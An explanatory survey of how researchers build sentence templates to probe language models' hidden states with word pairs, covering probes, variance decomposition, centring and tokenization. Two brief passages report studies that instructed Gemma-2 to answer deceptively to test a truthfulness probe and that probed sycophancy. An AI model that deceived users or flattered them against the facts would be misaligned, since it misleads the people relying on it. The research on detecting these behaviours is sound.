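# Sentence templates for probing language models with word pairs

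## Word pairs, hidden states and probes

A sentence template is a fixed sentence with one or two empty slots for the words under study. Researchers use templates to find out what a language model represents about a word, or about how two words relate. For the pair dog and animal, a researcher can run the sentence "The word dog relates to animal." through the model and record the numbers the model computes along the way. The researcher puts the other pairs, perhaps several thousand, through the same template, then trains a small classifier on the recorded numbers and checks whether it can tell which kind of relation holds between the words in pairs left out of its training.

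### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. "The word dog relates to animal." typically becomes seven tokens (six words and the full stop), not counting the special markers that some models add at the ends. Rarer words break into several pieces, so researchers have to choose which piece represents the word. Li and Subramani (2025) used the last piece in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, a comparison of 25 models.

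The model first uses a table to look up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. Each layer in turn then revises those vectors. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. The smallest GPT-2 model has 12 layers, so the seven-token sentence yields 84 hidden states of 768 numbers each. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and yields 224 hidden states, which are much longer. A researcher who wants "the model's representation of dog" has to choose from these hidden states. The token or tokens chosen are called the read position.

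Within a layer, attention passes information between tokens by adding a weighted mixture of other tokens' vectors to each token's new vector. In an encoder model such as BERT, every token can use the whole sentence, while in a decoder model such as GPT-2 or Llama, a token can use only itself and the tokens before it.

The sentences "The word dog relates to animal." and "The word dog relates to table." differ only in the last word. In a decoder model, the hidden state at "dog" is the same in both sentences at every layer, because the text up to that point is the same. In an encoder model, it differs from the first layer on. A classifier that gets only the "dog" vector from a decoder therefore has no information about the second word. It might still beat chance if "dog" appears more often in some relations than in others, but that would be a property of the word list. At "animal", or at the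 full stop after it, the hidden state in both kinds of model can depend on both words.

### What a probe measures

The small classifier is a probe. The model itself stays frozen; only the probe learns. Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, trained one for each layer of three decoder models, with five labels to choose from: synonym, antonym, hypernym (a more general word, as animal is for dog), hyponym (a more specific one, as beagle is for dog) and random, for pairs with no relation. A linear probe for this task computes five scores from a hidden state $h$,

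$$z = Wh + b,$$

and predicts the label with the highest score. $W$ has one row of weights per label and $b$ one constant per label. With GPT-2's 768 numbers per vector, that makes 3,845 values to learn.

There is more than one way to learn them. Diera and Scherp used logistic regression. Li and Subramani used ridge regression, which has a closed solution: stack the training vectors as rows of a matrix $X$ and the correct labels as rows of zeros and ones in $Y$, and (leaving out the constant, and with the weights transposed relative to the formula above) the weights are

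$$W = (X^{\top}X + \lambda I)^{-1}X^{\top}Y,$$

where $\lambda$ sets how strongly the fit penalises large weights. Researchers keep probes this simple on purpose. A powerful enough classifier might work out the relation by itself from the identities of the two words, and its success would then reveal little about the model.

Even a simple probe can memorise its training data, so it has to be scored on a test set that was not used in training. For word pairs, a random split is not enough. If "animal" is the second word of twenty training pairs, all of them hypernym pairs, the probe can learn to label any pair ending in "animal" as a hypernym pair and get the twenty-first right without using the first word. Keeping every test word out of the training set prevents this but leaves fewer pairs. HyperLex, a collection of 2,616 pairs, comes with both kinds of split. *No clues, good clues* (Pitarch,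 Bernad and colleagues, 2023) reports that the random split uses all the pairs, while the split by words keeps 1,487.

A second check is to train the same probe on meaningless labels. Li and Subramani gave each word form an arbitrary label and subtracted the probe's accuracy on those labels from its accuracy on the real ones. The difference is the probe's selectivity. In the early layers, linear probes predicted a word's base form (walk for walked) with an accuracy of 0.8 to 1.0, but selectivity was close to zero because the probes did about as well on the arbitrary labels. For inflection, such as plural or past tense, accuracy was similarly high and selectivity was 0.4 to 0.6.

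A probe that passes both checks establishes only a narrow claim. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a feature has a linear representation if some $W$ and $b$ predict it with an average error below a stated tolerance, for a particular model, at a particular location in it, over a particular distribution of inputs. The claim is well defined only if all of these are specified. In a template experiment, the inputs are all copies of one sentence with different words in it, so the template is part of the claim even if nobody mentions it.

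A low score is also hard to interpret, because a probe can miss information that a different choice of label would reveal. Lee and colleagues describe a small GPT model trained on records of the board game Othello. Probes that had to tell black stones from white ones reached only 62–75%, but probes on the same model reached 99% when they had to tell the current player's stones from the opponent's.

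A probe's success doesn't show that the model uses the feature the probe finds. Lee and colleagues distinguish the formation of a representation, in which the input leads to a hidden state from which the feature can be decoded, from its use, in which the hidden state affects the output through that feature. A probe tests formation, but testing use requires an intervention, which means changing the hidden state and checking whether the output changes.

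In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on a probe for truthfulness. They told the model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer deceptively when judging statements True or False. Then they split its hidden states into features with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a vector as a sum of a few directions from a large set. They ranked the features in two ways: by how well each lined up with the probe's weights, and by how strongly the model's preference for True over False responded to it. The two top-100 lists shared 12 features. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% to 27% of the model's answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%.

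Ranking the features on one half of the data and measuring on the other narrowed the gap to 12.2% against 8.5%, with random features still at 1%. So the features the probe ranks highest affect the model's behaviour only weakly, though more than random features do.

Two other papers report this mismatch. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) trained a probe only on trials where the model had chosen the wrong candidate. The probe recovered the right one from the final layer with an accuracy of 0.739, about 37 times the chance level. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision models that count objects. Probes easily read the count from final-layer tokens that no longer affected the prediction, but recovered little from middle-layer tokens that did affect it.

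For word pairs, it is therefore safe to say only that a linear probe can decode hypernymy from these hidden states in these sentences. Diera and Scherp also altered the features that their probes relied on, but they measured the effect on the probe's output and state that they make no claim about the words the model would produce.

### From a bare pair to a sentence

The material for such experiments mostly comes from dictionaries and word lists. WordNet, a large hand-built thesaurus of English, puts words with the same meaning into sets and links the sets by relations such as hypernymy. Diera and Scherp drew their pairs from it. Others use ready-made collections such as BLESS, EVALution and ROOT9. An entry consists of two words and a label, such as "dog, animal, hypernym", without a sentence containing the words. HyperLex replaces the label with a number, the median answer of at least ten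 people asked to what degree X is a type of Y, on a scale from 0 to 6.

Language models learn from running text and compute a word's vector afresh in every sentence. Pitarch and colleagues give two example sentences containing "bank" and "river". The bank is part of the river in "I play by the bank of the river" but not in "I will deposit the money in the bank beside the river". An encoder model gives "bank" a different vector in each sentence, and so does a decoder model, since the words before "bank" also differ. A model's vector for "bank" therefore depends on the sentence and the layer, so anyone who starts from a word list has to supply a sentence.

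A template supplies it by rule. Pitarch and colleagues define a template as a function from pairs of words to sentences,

$$T: V \times V \to S,$$

where $V$ is the vocabulary and $S$ the set of all sentences. The function leaves its own text alone and changes only the slots, so one can write it out as

$$T(a, b) = \text{prefix} + a + \text{infix} + b + \text{suffix}.$$

The prefix is the text before the first slot, the infix is the text between the slots, and the suffix is the text after the second slot. In "The word dog relates to animal.", the prefix is "The word", the infix is "relates to", and the suffix is the full stop. T(dog, animal) and T(animal, dog) are different sentences, as they should be when a relation holds in only one direction.

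Diera and Scherp put each of their word pairs into three templates. The running example is the first template with a full stop added. Pitarch and colleagues tried several others, including a longer one.

| Template | Prefix | Infix | Suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word A relates to B. | The word | relates to | . |
| A and B are connected | (none) | and | are connected |
| Consider A and B together | Consider | and | together |
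| Today, I finally discovered the relation between A and B. | Today, I finally discovered the relation between | and | . |

Any of the three parts can be empty. Pitarch and colleagues also tested inputs containing only the two words and a separator token between them, which are templates under their definition. A template for single words, such as "This is a ___", has one slot and no infix.

### Where the practice came from

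Computational linguists used fixed wording to study word relations long before they had hidden states to read, but they searched existing text for word pairs instead of inserting chosen pairs into a template. Hearst (1992), in *Automatic Acquisition of Hyponyms from Large Text Corpora*, looked for constructions such as "X, such as Y", which nearly always signal that Y is a kind of X. The method needs no prior knowledge of the words, but it only finds pairs that someone has written together in the right construction, which is rarer than one might expect. In 8.6 million words of an encyclopedia, Hearst found 7,067 sentences containing "such as", and only 152 relations in them met the experiment's restriction to nearly bare nouns.

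Hearst's definition of hyponymy, adapted from the makers of WordNet, already uses a sentence template. A word L0 is a hyponym of a word L1 if native speakers accept the sentence "An L0 is a (kind of) L1".

The language models of the early 2010s used static vectors, meaning that each word had one fixed vector. A researcher could represent the relation between king and queen by subtracting one vector from the other, so for a while sentences seemed unnecessary. The results were uneven. Lee and colleagues note that GloVe, a well-known set of static vectors, reportedly got 75% on one set of analogy questions and under 30% on a larger one. Patterns, an older method, held up well, at least for hypernyms. Nickel, Kiela and Roller (2018) found in *Hearst Patterns Revisited* that simple patterns consistently beat methods based on the contexts in which words appear.

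With contextual models, researchers went back to using sentences, because these models have no hidden states to compare without an input. *RelBERT* (Ushio, Camacho-Collados and Schockaert, 2023) describes this history, from patterns to vector differences to its own method, which feeds each pair to a language model in a fixed template and combines the resulting vectors.

Holding the sentence fixed as an experimental control is an older practice from phonetics. In *Spelling convention sensitivity in neural language models*, Nielsen, Kirov and Roark (2023) tested whether processing one British spelling makes a model more likely to predict another. They put their word pairs into fixed sentences so that only the pair would vary. They credit this approach to linguists who record words in fixed contexts to avoid stray acoustic variation, usually in sentences that mention the word without using it.

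Phoneticians still use such sentences, which they call carrier phrases or frames. Celata and Rossi (2026), in *Morphology beyond the morpheme*, had Austrian speakers read German words in "Ich habe X gesagt" ("I said X") to keep the neighbouring sounds and sentence melody the same for every word. In a study of Quebec French, *Using Mahalanobis Distances to Investigate Second Dialect Acquisition*, speakers read the same words in ordinary sentences, in one fixed carrier sentence, and alone.

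Phoneticians also found early that the frame affects how people pronounce the word. In *Interaction Between Test Word Duration and Length of Utterance*, Lehiste (1974) had three speakers read 122 words and nonsense words in three frames, for a total of 1,098 utterances. The words lasted an average of 649 milliseconds in "Say … instead", 610 in "The word … is sometimes a useful example", and 597 in "Sometimes it's useful to say the word … instead". Words were shorter on average in longer utterances, though individual speakers departed from this pattern on some of the word lists. The speakers had timed the word as part of the sentence, which contradicted a remark Lehiste had often heard from colleagues, that people pronounce a word in a frame just as they would alone.

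## What holding the sentence constant removes and what it leaves

A language model uses the sentence around a word to compute its vector, so a template affects every hidden state. A researcher can subtract the part of that effect that is the same for every item, but the rest depends on the word. For example, "This is a ___" forces "walk" to be a noun but changes much less about "table", which is usually a noun.

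### Four parts of a hidden state

Suppose a researcher runs $P$ word pairs through each of $K$ templates and always records the hidden state at the same layer and read position. Let $h_{t,p}$ be the vector for pair $p$ in template $t$. It splits into four parts:

$$h_{t,p} = \mu + \tau_t + \pi_p + \gamma_{t,p}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of all $K \times P$ vectors. The template offset $\tau_t$ is the average of template $t$'s vectors, minus $\mu$. The word-pair part $\pi_p$ is the average of pair $p$'s vectors across the templates, minus $\mu$. The interaction $\gamma_{t,p}$ is what remains of the vector for template $t$ and pair $p$ after subtracting these three.

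Here is a made-up case in which each hidden state is a single number:

| | dog, animal | dog, table | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template 1 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Template 2 | 9 | 5 | 7 |
| Average | 7 | 4 | 5.5 |

The template offsets are −1.5 and +1.5, and the word-pair parts are +1.5 and −1.5. For "dog, animal" in template 2, the first three parts add up to 8.5 (5.5 + 1.5 + 1.5). The recorded value is 9, so the interaction is 0.5.

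Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, use the same kind of split and point out that it is an exact identity, known in statistics as the ANOVA decomposition. Treating the parts as separate things inside the network is a simplification, because a transformer does not compute a template vector and a pair vector and then add them. All four parts can also change if the researcher adds a template or drops some pairs.

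The model is most useful when the interaction is small, and a researcher can check this. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) measures how much of the explained variance is due to the interaction:

$$\eta^2_{\text{interaction}} = \frac{R^2_{\text{full}} - R^2_{\text{additive}}}{R^2_{\text{full}}}$$

$R^2$ is the share of the variance that a model explains. It is calculated first with the interaction and then without it. In the table above, the squared deviations from 5.5 sum to 19, and the interactions account for 1 of that, or about 5%.

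Some interaction is expected because transformers are not linear. In *Everyone Was Right*, Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on artificial languages, including some in which the effects of a word and its grammatical class were additive. A linear network cannot create an interaction from such input. Networks with ReLU, a common nonlinear unit, produced a small interaction that was detectable in 45% of runs, compared with the 5% expected by chance.

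They then measured six pretrained language models on words that occur both as nouns and as verbs, such as "walk", and on nouns that occur both as subjects and as objects. The interaction between word and class made up less than 1% of the variation among the word-and-class averages before the first layer. It grew with depth, to between 5% and 24% depending on the model and the kind of class. The second factor was grammatical class, so these figures don't estimate the interaction between word and template, but they suggest that later layers need more checking than early ones.

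A probe can still find information in a small interaction. Houghton and colleagues removed each word's average and the direction that separates nouns from verbs in general. A probe trained on what was left could still tell a word's noun uses from its verb uses, with an accuracy of 0.90 in one model and 0.94 in another (chance was 0.50).

For word pairs there is a second kind of interaction, and this one is what the researcher is looking for. The word-pair part for words $a$ and $b$ splits further:

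$$\pi_{a,b} = \alpha_a + \beta_b + \delta_{a,b}$$

The first two terms each depend on one word, so only $\delta_{a,b}$ depends on the combination. Arora and colleagues used a prompt that gives two dates, then a third, and asks for the date that follows the third by the same interval. If the months are January, March and May, the answer is July. They varied the three months independently and kept everything else fixed. Since every month occurred with every other, the interval between the first two could appear only in a joint term. In the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B, the joint term for those two months was organised by the interval, and removing it at about layers 15 to 17 sharply reduced the model's accuracy.

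Holding the sentence constant does not separate $\delta_{a,b}$ from the single-word terms. A probe can still rely on $\beta_b$ alone, so researchers have to keep the test words out of its training set whichever template they use.

### What subtraction and averaging remove

Take two pairs, $p$ and $q$, in the same template. Their difference is

$$h_{t,p} - h_{t,q} = (\pi_p - \pi_q) + (\gamma_{t,p} - \gamma_{t,q})$$

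When two word pairs are compared in the same template, the overall mean and the template offset cancel, but the interactions between template and word pair remain. In the table, the two pairs differ by 2 in template 1 and by 4 in template 2, although their word-pair parts differ by 3. A researcher with only one template could not detect this discrepancy.

If the pairs are in different templates, the offsets do not cancel either. "Dog, animal" in template 1 and "dog, table" in template 2 both have the value 5, so the difference between the pairs disappears.

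Averaging over several templates reduces the interaction, but only the part of it that varies independently from one template to the next. Suppose the templates all belong to one family, and write the interaction as $\gamma_{t,p} = b_p + e_{t,p}$, where $b_p$ is what the whole family does to pair $p$ and $e_{t,p}$ is independent noise with mean zero. (The parts are now defined relative to all the templates the researcher might have used.) The average interaction over $K$ templates is then

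$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=1}^{K}\gamma_{t,p} = b_p + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=1}^{K}e_{t,p}$$

The typical size of the second term shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$. Four templates halve it, and 24 reduce it to about a fifth. The first term, $b_p$, does not shrink. If every template has the form "This is a ___" or "That was a ___", the average for "walk" describes the noun, no matter how many templates there are.

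The researcher cannot find this bias by decomposing the data either. Within a fixed set of templates, the interactions for each pair sum to zero by definition, so the decomposition attributes $b_p$ to the word pair. Finding the bias requires templates of a different kind, which is one reason to test a probe on templates it was not trained on.

### Cosine similarity

Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, so it runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (right angle) to −1 (opposite directions). The vectors (0, 1) and (0, −1) have a cosine of −1. Now let a template add the offset (10, 0) to both:

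$$\cos\big((10,1),(10,-1)\big) = \frac{10 \cdot 10 - 1 \cdot 1}{\sqrt{101}\,\sqrt{101}} = \frac{99}{101} \approx 0.98$$

Two opposite vectors now point in almost the same direction. The distance between them is still 2, because adding the same vector to both doesn't change it. Subtracting their mean, (10, 0), restores the original vectors and their cosine of −1.

Researchers call this step centring. For a template experiment it means subtracting the average over all the pairs in the same template:

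$$\tilde h_{t,p} = h_{t,p} - \frac{1}{P}\sum_{q=1}^{P}h_{t,q} = \pi_p + \gamma_{t,p}$$

The mean has to come from many items. With just two, as in the example, the centred vectors point in opposite directions, so their cosine is −1 whatever the original vectors were.

Offsets this large occur in practice. *The False Resonance* (2026) compared random pairs of speech recordings using vectors from emotion2vec, a model meant to represent the emotion in a voice. The cosines were consistently between 0.92 and 0.98. This narrow range made it hard to tell similar emotions from different ones, so the mean had to be subtracted first. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, ran 948 social situations through the language model Gemma-2, using system prompts (standing instructions placed before the conversation) to give it different personalities. The cosine was about 0.99 for two personalities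 in the same situation, and almost the same for one personality in two situations.

In *From Associations to Activations*, Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) centred the vectors of 5,000 nouns before comparing them. One of their contexts was the template "What is the meaning of the word ___?" They calculated a separate mean for each model, layer and context, as the formula requires, because the offset differs in each. The offset can also grow with depth. Arora and colleagues found that hidden-state vectors get much longer in later layers and that most of the growth is in the mean.

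Some transformers have a few dimensions with very large values that also vary a lot between items, and these can dominate the cosine even after centring. Houghton and colleagues therefore also divided each dimension by its standard deviation. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) centred before computing any of their measures but kept these dimensions for the main results. In a separate analysis, removing them improved their method's predictions.

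The effect of centring also depends on which words are used to compute the mean. If every word on the list names an animal, centring removes whatever the animals have in common. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) takes the mean from 100 separate baseline words, so it doesn't depend on the words under study. This makes results from different word lists easier to compare, though the mean still depends on which baseline words are chosen.

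### A linear probe in a new template

An offset does not harm a linear probe trained and used on a single template. Adding $\tau$ to every input changes the scores from $Wh + b$ to $Wh + (W\tau + b)$, and training can adjust $b$ to compensate. The offset becomes a problem when the researcher applies the same probe to another template.

Suppose the probe uses a single number for each item. In the training template, one class is at +1 and the other at −1, with the threshold at 0, so the probe classifies every item correctly. A new template adds 1.5 to every number. The classes are now at 2.5 and 0.5, both above the threshold, so the probe assigns every item to the first class. With equal numbers of items in each class, accuracy falls to 50%. The distance between the classes hasn't changed, and subtracting the new template's mean of 1.5 puts them back at +1 and −1.

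Jain and colleagues encountered nearly this situation. They trained a probe to distinguish three kinds of sycophancy: agreeing with users at the expense of the facts, whether out of warmth, to win approval, or to avoid conflict. The training prompts assigned the model a personality, while the test prompts created the same pressures through the situation alone. At layer 22, the probe classified 45% of the test prompts correctly, compared with 33% by chance. Accuracy rose to 81.7% after the researchers standardised each set with its own mean and standard deviation.

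A new probe trained on the kind of prompt used in the test reached 100% at that layer, so standardising did not fully close the gap. Jain and colleagues explain that centring removes only a constant shift. If the system prompt also rotates or stretches the arrangement of the classes, centring does not undo that change.

In the one-number example, such a change might put the first class at 0.5 and the second at 2.5. The mean is still 1.5, but subtracting it leaves the classes at −1 and +1, on the wrong sides of the threshold, so the probe gets every item wrong. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) proves the general case, using a probe trained to tell squares from circles among red shapes and then tested on blue ones. The probe transfers to the extent that the direction from circle to square is the same for both colours. If the two directions are at right angles, the probe's score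 does not separate the blue shapes, and if they are opposite, the probe classifies blue squares as circles and blue circles as squares.

Centring did not help in one brain-imaging study. *Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure* (2026) examined why classifiers for the type of MRI scan do poorly on scans from another dataset. Subtracting each dataset's mean made no significant difference for any of the models, so the failure was not due to a simple shift. Transfer did tend to be better where the directions separating the scan types were more consistent between datasets. A researcher whose probe fails in a new template can likewise test whether subtracting each template's mean helps.

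That study also addressed a weakness of centring, which is that the mean depends on the mix of classes. If all the items in the example's new template belonged to the first class, their mean would be 2.5, and subtracting it would put them all on the threshold. The study repeated the analysis with a mean that gave each class equal weight, and the results agreed to within 0.01. This version requires the new items' labels, so it can serve as a diagnostic but can't be used to probe unlabelled data.

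### Why every word gets the same sentences

A shared sentence is a better control than a separate sentence for each word, though separate sentences, perhaps taken from a corpus, might seem more natural. If each word has its own sentence, each item has its own offset, and the difference between two items includes the difference between their sentences. No calculation can separate this from the difference between the words when there is only one sentence per word.

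The sentences also differ systematically. A sentence with "dog" is likely to contain "lead", "bark" or "walk", and attention mixes those words into the vector for "dog". Two words may then look similar because they appear alongside similar words, even if the model had learned nothing about either one. The problem is worse for pairs, because a sentence that contains both "dog" and "animal" may say "animals such as dogs", and a probe could pick up the relation from "such as". A random pair may not appear together in any sentence.

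In the models that Houghton and colleagues measured, 56% to 72% of the variation between tokens was specific to the word's context. Researchers who use natural sentences therefore average over many of them, such as 50 per word in *Where meaning lives* (2026). Averaging reduces the effect of any single sentence, but not the effect of the words that usually appear around the target word, which is common to all the sentences and behaves like $b_p$ in the formula above.

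In *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*, Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026) mainly asked whether models trained only on images learn what written words mean. They showed these models pictures of each word on the same 96 photographic backgrounds. They explain that they used the same sentences throughout for the text models because they needed text vectors made in a similar way to compare with the image results.

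They wrote 24 templates, including "The word is ___.", "Spell ___.", "Next up: ___." and "A sign showing ___." Each has four variants that differ in punctuation, tense or a function word, which makes 96 sentences. They put each of the 1,561 items on their list (1,481 words and names, and 80 invented words) into every sentence. They took the hidden state at the last token of each sentence, averaged the 96 vectors for each item, and subtracted the mean over the whole list.

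The templates differ in grammatical type because, as Gjølbye and colleagues write, "an average keeps whatever its carriers share". The variants mainly serve as repeats. "The word is ___." and "The word was ___." probably affect a word in much the same way, so the 96 sentences reduce the interaction less than 96 unrelated ones would. Every template also had to accept any item on the list, whether adjective, verb, brand or invented word, so many present the item as something written or spoken. Centring removes any effect this has equally on every item, but effects on particular words stay in the average.

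For three text models, these vectors placed a word's synonym among its ten nearest neighbours in 69% to 74% of cases. The method therefore preserves a good deal of meaning, but the study did not test whether fewer templates would have worked as well.

In the same study, a name's vector depended on the list used to centre it. For the image models, 43 names were on two lists with different means, so each had two different vectors.

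### Sentence position in BERT

*What do you mean, BERT?* (Mickus, Paperno and colleagues, 2019) gave an early warning about offsets. BERT was trained partly to judge whether two sentences had been neighbours in the original text. To mark which sentence a token belongs to, it adds one learned vector to every token of the first sentence and another to every token of the second. Each layer adds its result to its input instead of replacing it, so some of this marking survives to the last layer. Mickus and colleagues derived this from the architecture and called it a systematic offset.

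They then fed BERT pairs of consecutive sentences from books and compared the final vectors of the same word in first and second position. The vectors from each position were closer to their own average than to the other position's average. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a group's own average always fits the group at least as well as any other point does. The differences were also smallest for the most frequent words, as expected if much of the effect were sampling noise.

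In a second experiment, Mickus and colleagues used BERT's vectors to estimate how closely pairs of sentences were related and compared the estimates with human ratings. The correlations on two benchmarks were 0.36 and 0.37 when both sentences were in one input, and 0.48 and 0.59 when each sentence had its own input. The offset may explain part of the difference, but sentences in one input can also affect each other through attention.

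BERT also adds a vector for each token's position in the input, and this affects the hidden states too. Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, split hidden states into an overall mean, a part for position, a part for the text and a remainder. The size of the position part relative to the centred hidden states was 0.76 to 0.84 in BERT and GPT-2, but only 0.07 to 0.21 in Llama 2.

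A template does not fully control position, because words differ in token count. In "The word A relates to B.", a three-token first word pushes everything after it two places further along than a one-token word does, so the offset at B is not exactly the same for every pair. Arora and colleagues guarded against this in the parts of their prompt that they varied for robustness, using only names, nouns and dates that split into the same number of tokens.

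## Writing a template that fits every pair

Subtracting a template's mean removes only what the template adds equally to every item. If the sentence is normal with "dog" but ungrammatical with "happy", that difference is part of the interaction between template and item, so the subtraction doesn't remove it. A researcher therefore needs a sentence that is acceptable with every pair on the list. Its fixed words also have to be neutral between the answers the experiment has to tell apart.

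### Sentences that accept any word

Word lists can include verbs and adjectives as well as nouns. Diera and Scherp first dropped words of one or two letters and any word with a capital letter, a hyphen or an underscore. They then kept WordNet's balance of parts of speech, which gave them 66% nouns, 23% verbs and 11% adjectives. A template that accepts only nouns would not fit about a third of their list.

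Here are six pairs in two templates:

| Pair | "I saw a A and a B." | "She wrote the words A and B." |
|---|---|---|
| dog, table | I saw a dog and a table. | She wrote the words dog and table. |
| apple, fruit | I saw a apple and a fruit. | She wrote the words apple and fruit. |
| water, liquid | I saw a water and a liquid. | She wrote the words water and liquid. |
| wheels, car | I saw a wheels and a car. | She wrote the words wheels and car. |
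| happy, sad | I saw a happy and a sad. | She wrote the words happy and sad. |
| walk, move | I saw a walk and a move. | She wrote the words walk and move. |

Replacing "a" with "the" would make the first template work for apple, water and wheels, but not for happy and sad. The problem with the last pair is easier to overlook, because "I saw a walk and a move" is more or less grammatical even though it turns two verbs into nouns. All six pairs fit the second template, because people can write down any word.

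Word pairs that don't fit the template are a bigger problem when they are more common in some relations than in others. WordNet has no hypernyms for adjectives, so in an experiment with Diera and Scherp's five labels, a pair of adjectives can only be a synonym, antonym or random pair. If the template is ungrammatical with adjectives, a probe that detects ungrammatical sentences can rule out the other two labels without any information about the relation. A better template only partly solves this, because hidden states also encode a word's part of speech in grammatical sentences. The researcher also has to balance the parts of speech across the relations, or report results for each one separately.

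The alternative is to restrict the list. Schiekiera and colleagues kept only nouns. Proietti and Lenci (2025) did the same in *The quasi-semantic competence of LLMs*, a study of how language models handle parts and wholes, so they could use sentences such as "The wheel is a part of the car." The verb still had to change with the noun's number, as in "Is the tail a part of the dog?" and "Are the seeds a part of the zucchini?", so the template text was not identical for every pair. Proietti and Lenci also prepared a version of one word list with every part in its base form, which mostly avoids this problem. The template "She wrote the words A and B" works unchanged for both singular and plural nouns.

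### Using a word and mentioning it

A sentence can use a word, as "The dog ran" uses dog to talk about an animal, or mention it, as "The word dog has three letters" does to talk about the word itself. Schneider and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *Speaking of Language*, treat mentions as part of metalanguage, or language about language. One of their examples is a sentence explaining that the expression "kick the bucket" is an idiom meaning "die". A mentioned word can be any part of speech, because it serves as a name for itself.

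Some templates mark only one word of the pair as being mentioned rather than used. In "The word dog relates to animal", "the word" introduces dog but not animal, which looks like an ordinary noun with its article missing. Others, such as "Consider walk and move together", mark neither word. "The word dog relates to the word animal" marks both, so the two slots differ only in order.

Mentioning a word instead of using it has drawbacks, though nobody knows how serious they are. One likely drawback is that a mention doesn't indicate which sense of the word is meant. "The word bank" fits a river bank and a savings bank equally well. The dictionary entry behind a pair usually concerns one sense, and the model's vector may reflect another, or a mixture.

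Pitarch and colleagues looked for this kind of harm in models they trained to classify relations. They measured a pair's ambiguity by multiplying the number of WordNet senses of one word by the number for the other. This product averaged 108.5 for pairs the models always got right and 120.6 for pairs they always got wrong, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is only mildly reassuring, because most of their word lists derive from one whose makers avoided ambiguous words.

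A mention may also draw the model towards spelling and away from meaning, since text that continues from "She wrote the word dog" could well be about handwriting. It is not clear whether hidden states differ between use and mention, and Schneider and Anastasopoulos list this among their open research questions. They also cite a 2024 paper by Gligorić and colleagues on systems that fail to tell use from mention and so censor people who quote hateful language to oppose it. If language models confuse the two that easily, a mentioned word may keep most of the meaning it has in use. The templates of Gjølbye and colleagues, many of which mention the word, preserved a good deal of its meaning. The two kinds of template have not yet been compared on the same words.

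Use templates have drawbacks even when the words fit. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (Cao, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Garcia (2021) with sentences such as "we're going to the airport by coach". Garcia replaced "coach" with "bus" and with "bicycle" and checked whether "coach" was closer to "bus" than to "bicycle". In BERT it was closer in fewer than half of the cases, while in static vectors, which ignore the sentence, it was closer in more than half. The sentence shows that "coach" means a vehicle and not a trainer, but it also pushes "bicycle" towards the same meaning.

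### Quotation marks and split words

Quotation marks, the obvious way to signal a mention, can change the tokens of the word inside them. Many tokenizers, including those of GPT-2, RoBERTa and Llama 3.1, store the space before a word as part of its first token. *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (2026), which tries to recover Llama 3.1's word vectors from readers' brain activity, gives the example of "corkscrew". Llama 3.1 splits it into "c" with a space in front, "orks" and "crew". There is no space between an opening quotation mark and the word, so at least the first token must be different.

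A researcher who compares a quoted template with an unquoted one therefore changes the word's tokens as well as its surroundings. The tokens also change when a template begins with a slot, as in "A and B are connected", because the first word has no space in front of it. BERT's tokenizer instead marks the pieces that continue a word and ignores the spaces. Pitarch and colleagues had to adapt their formats to each model because of this difference.

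Splitting a word also affects how well the model represents it. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, took words that Llama 2 7B normally reads as one token and fed them to the model in two pieces. Near the end of the network, they compared the hidden state at the last piece with that of the intact word. The cosine was 0.94 for "fo" + "lder" but only 0.51 for "fo" + "od". After "ad" + "vanced", the model predicted sensible continuations such as "technology". After "advance" + "d", it predicted "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" had started a new word (draft, diet). The model's top prediction for the next token matched its prediction for the intact word in 78% of cases among the fifth of words with the highest cosines, but in only 24% among the lowest fifth.

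Busigin and Pinter copied parts of the computation from successful splits into failed ones to trace how the model reassembles a word. Attention in an early layer passes a weak signal from the first piece to the last. That layer's feed-forward network, which processes each token separately, then combines the signal with the last piece's own vector. The whole process took 1 to 5 layers in models with rotary position encoding, such as Llama, and 5 to 10 in models that learn a separate vector for each position, such as GPT-2. Until the process finishes, the vector at the last piece does not represent the whole word.

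These splits were artificial. The study left out words that the tokenizer always splits, because they have no intact version to compare with. Models were trained on those words in their usual pieces and probably handle them better than splits like "advance" + "d".

The choice of words can reduce this problem, but no template solves it. The strictest option is to keep only words that are a single token in that template. Proietti and Lenci kept split words, combined the vectors of their pieces, and excluded multiword terms. Diera and Scherp's filter excludes terms with hyphens or underscores but keeps "corkscrew".

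If split words stay in, token counts are worth comparing across the relations. Specific words tend to be rarer and longer than general ones, as with "corkscrew" and "tool", so the token count could reveal which word is the hypernym.

### What the infix asserts

The words between the slots can name a relation ("is a kind of"), suggest that one exists ("relates to") or leave open whether one exists ("and").

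Proietti and Lenci needed a template that names the relation, because they compared the probability that a model assigned to "The wheel is a part of the car" with the probability of "The car is a part of the wheel". If "and" had joined the two words, neither order would have been incorrect. Two versions of Llama 2 7B gave the correct order the higher probability in about 75% of cases, well above a baseline of random pairs such as zebra and table.

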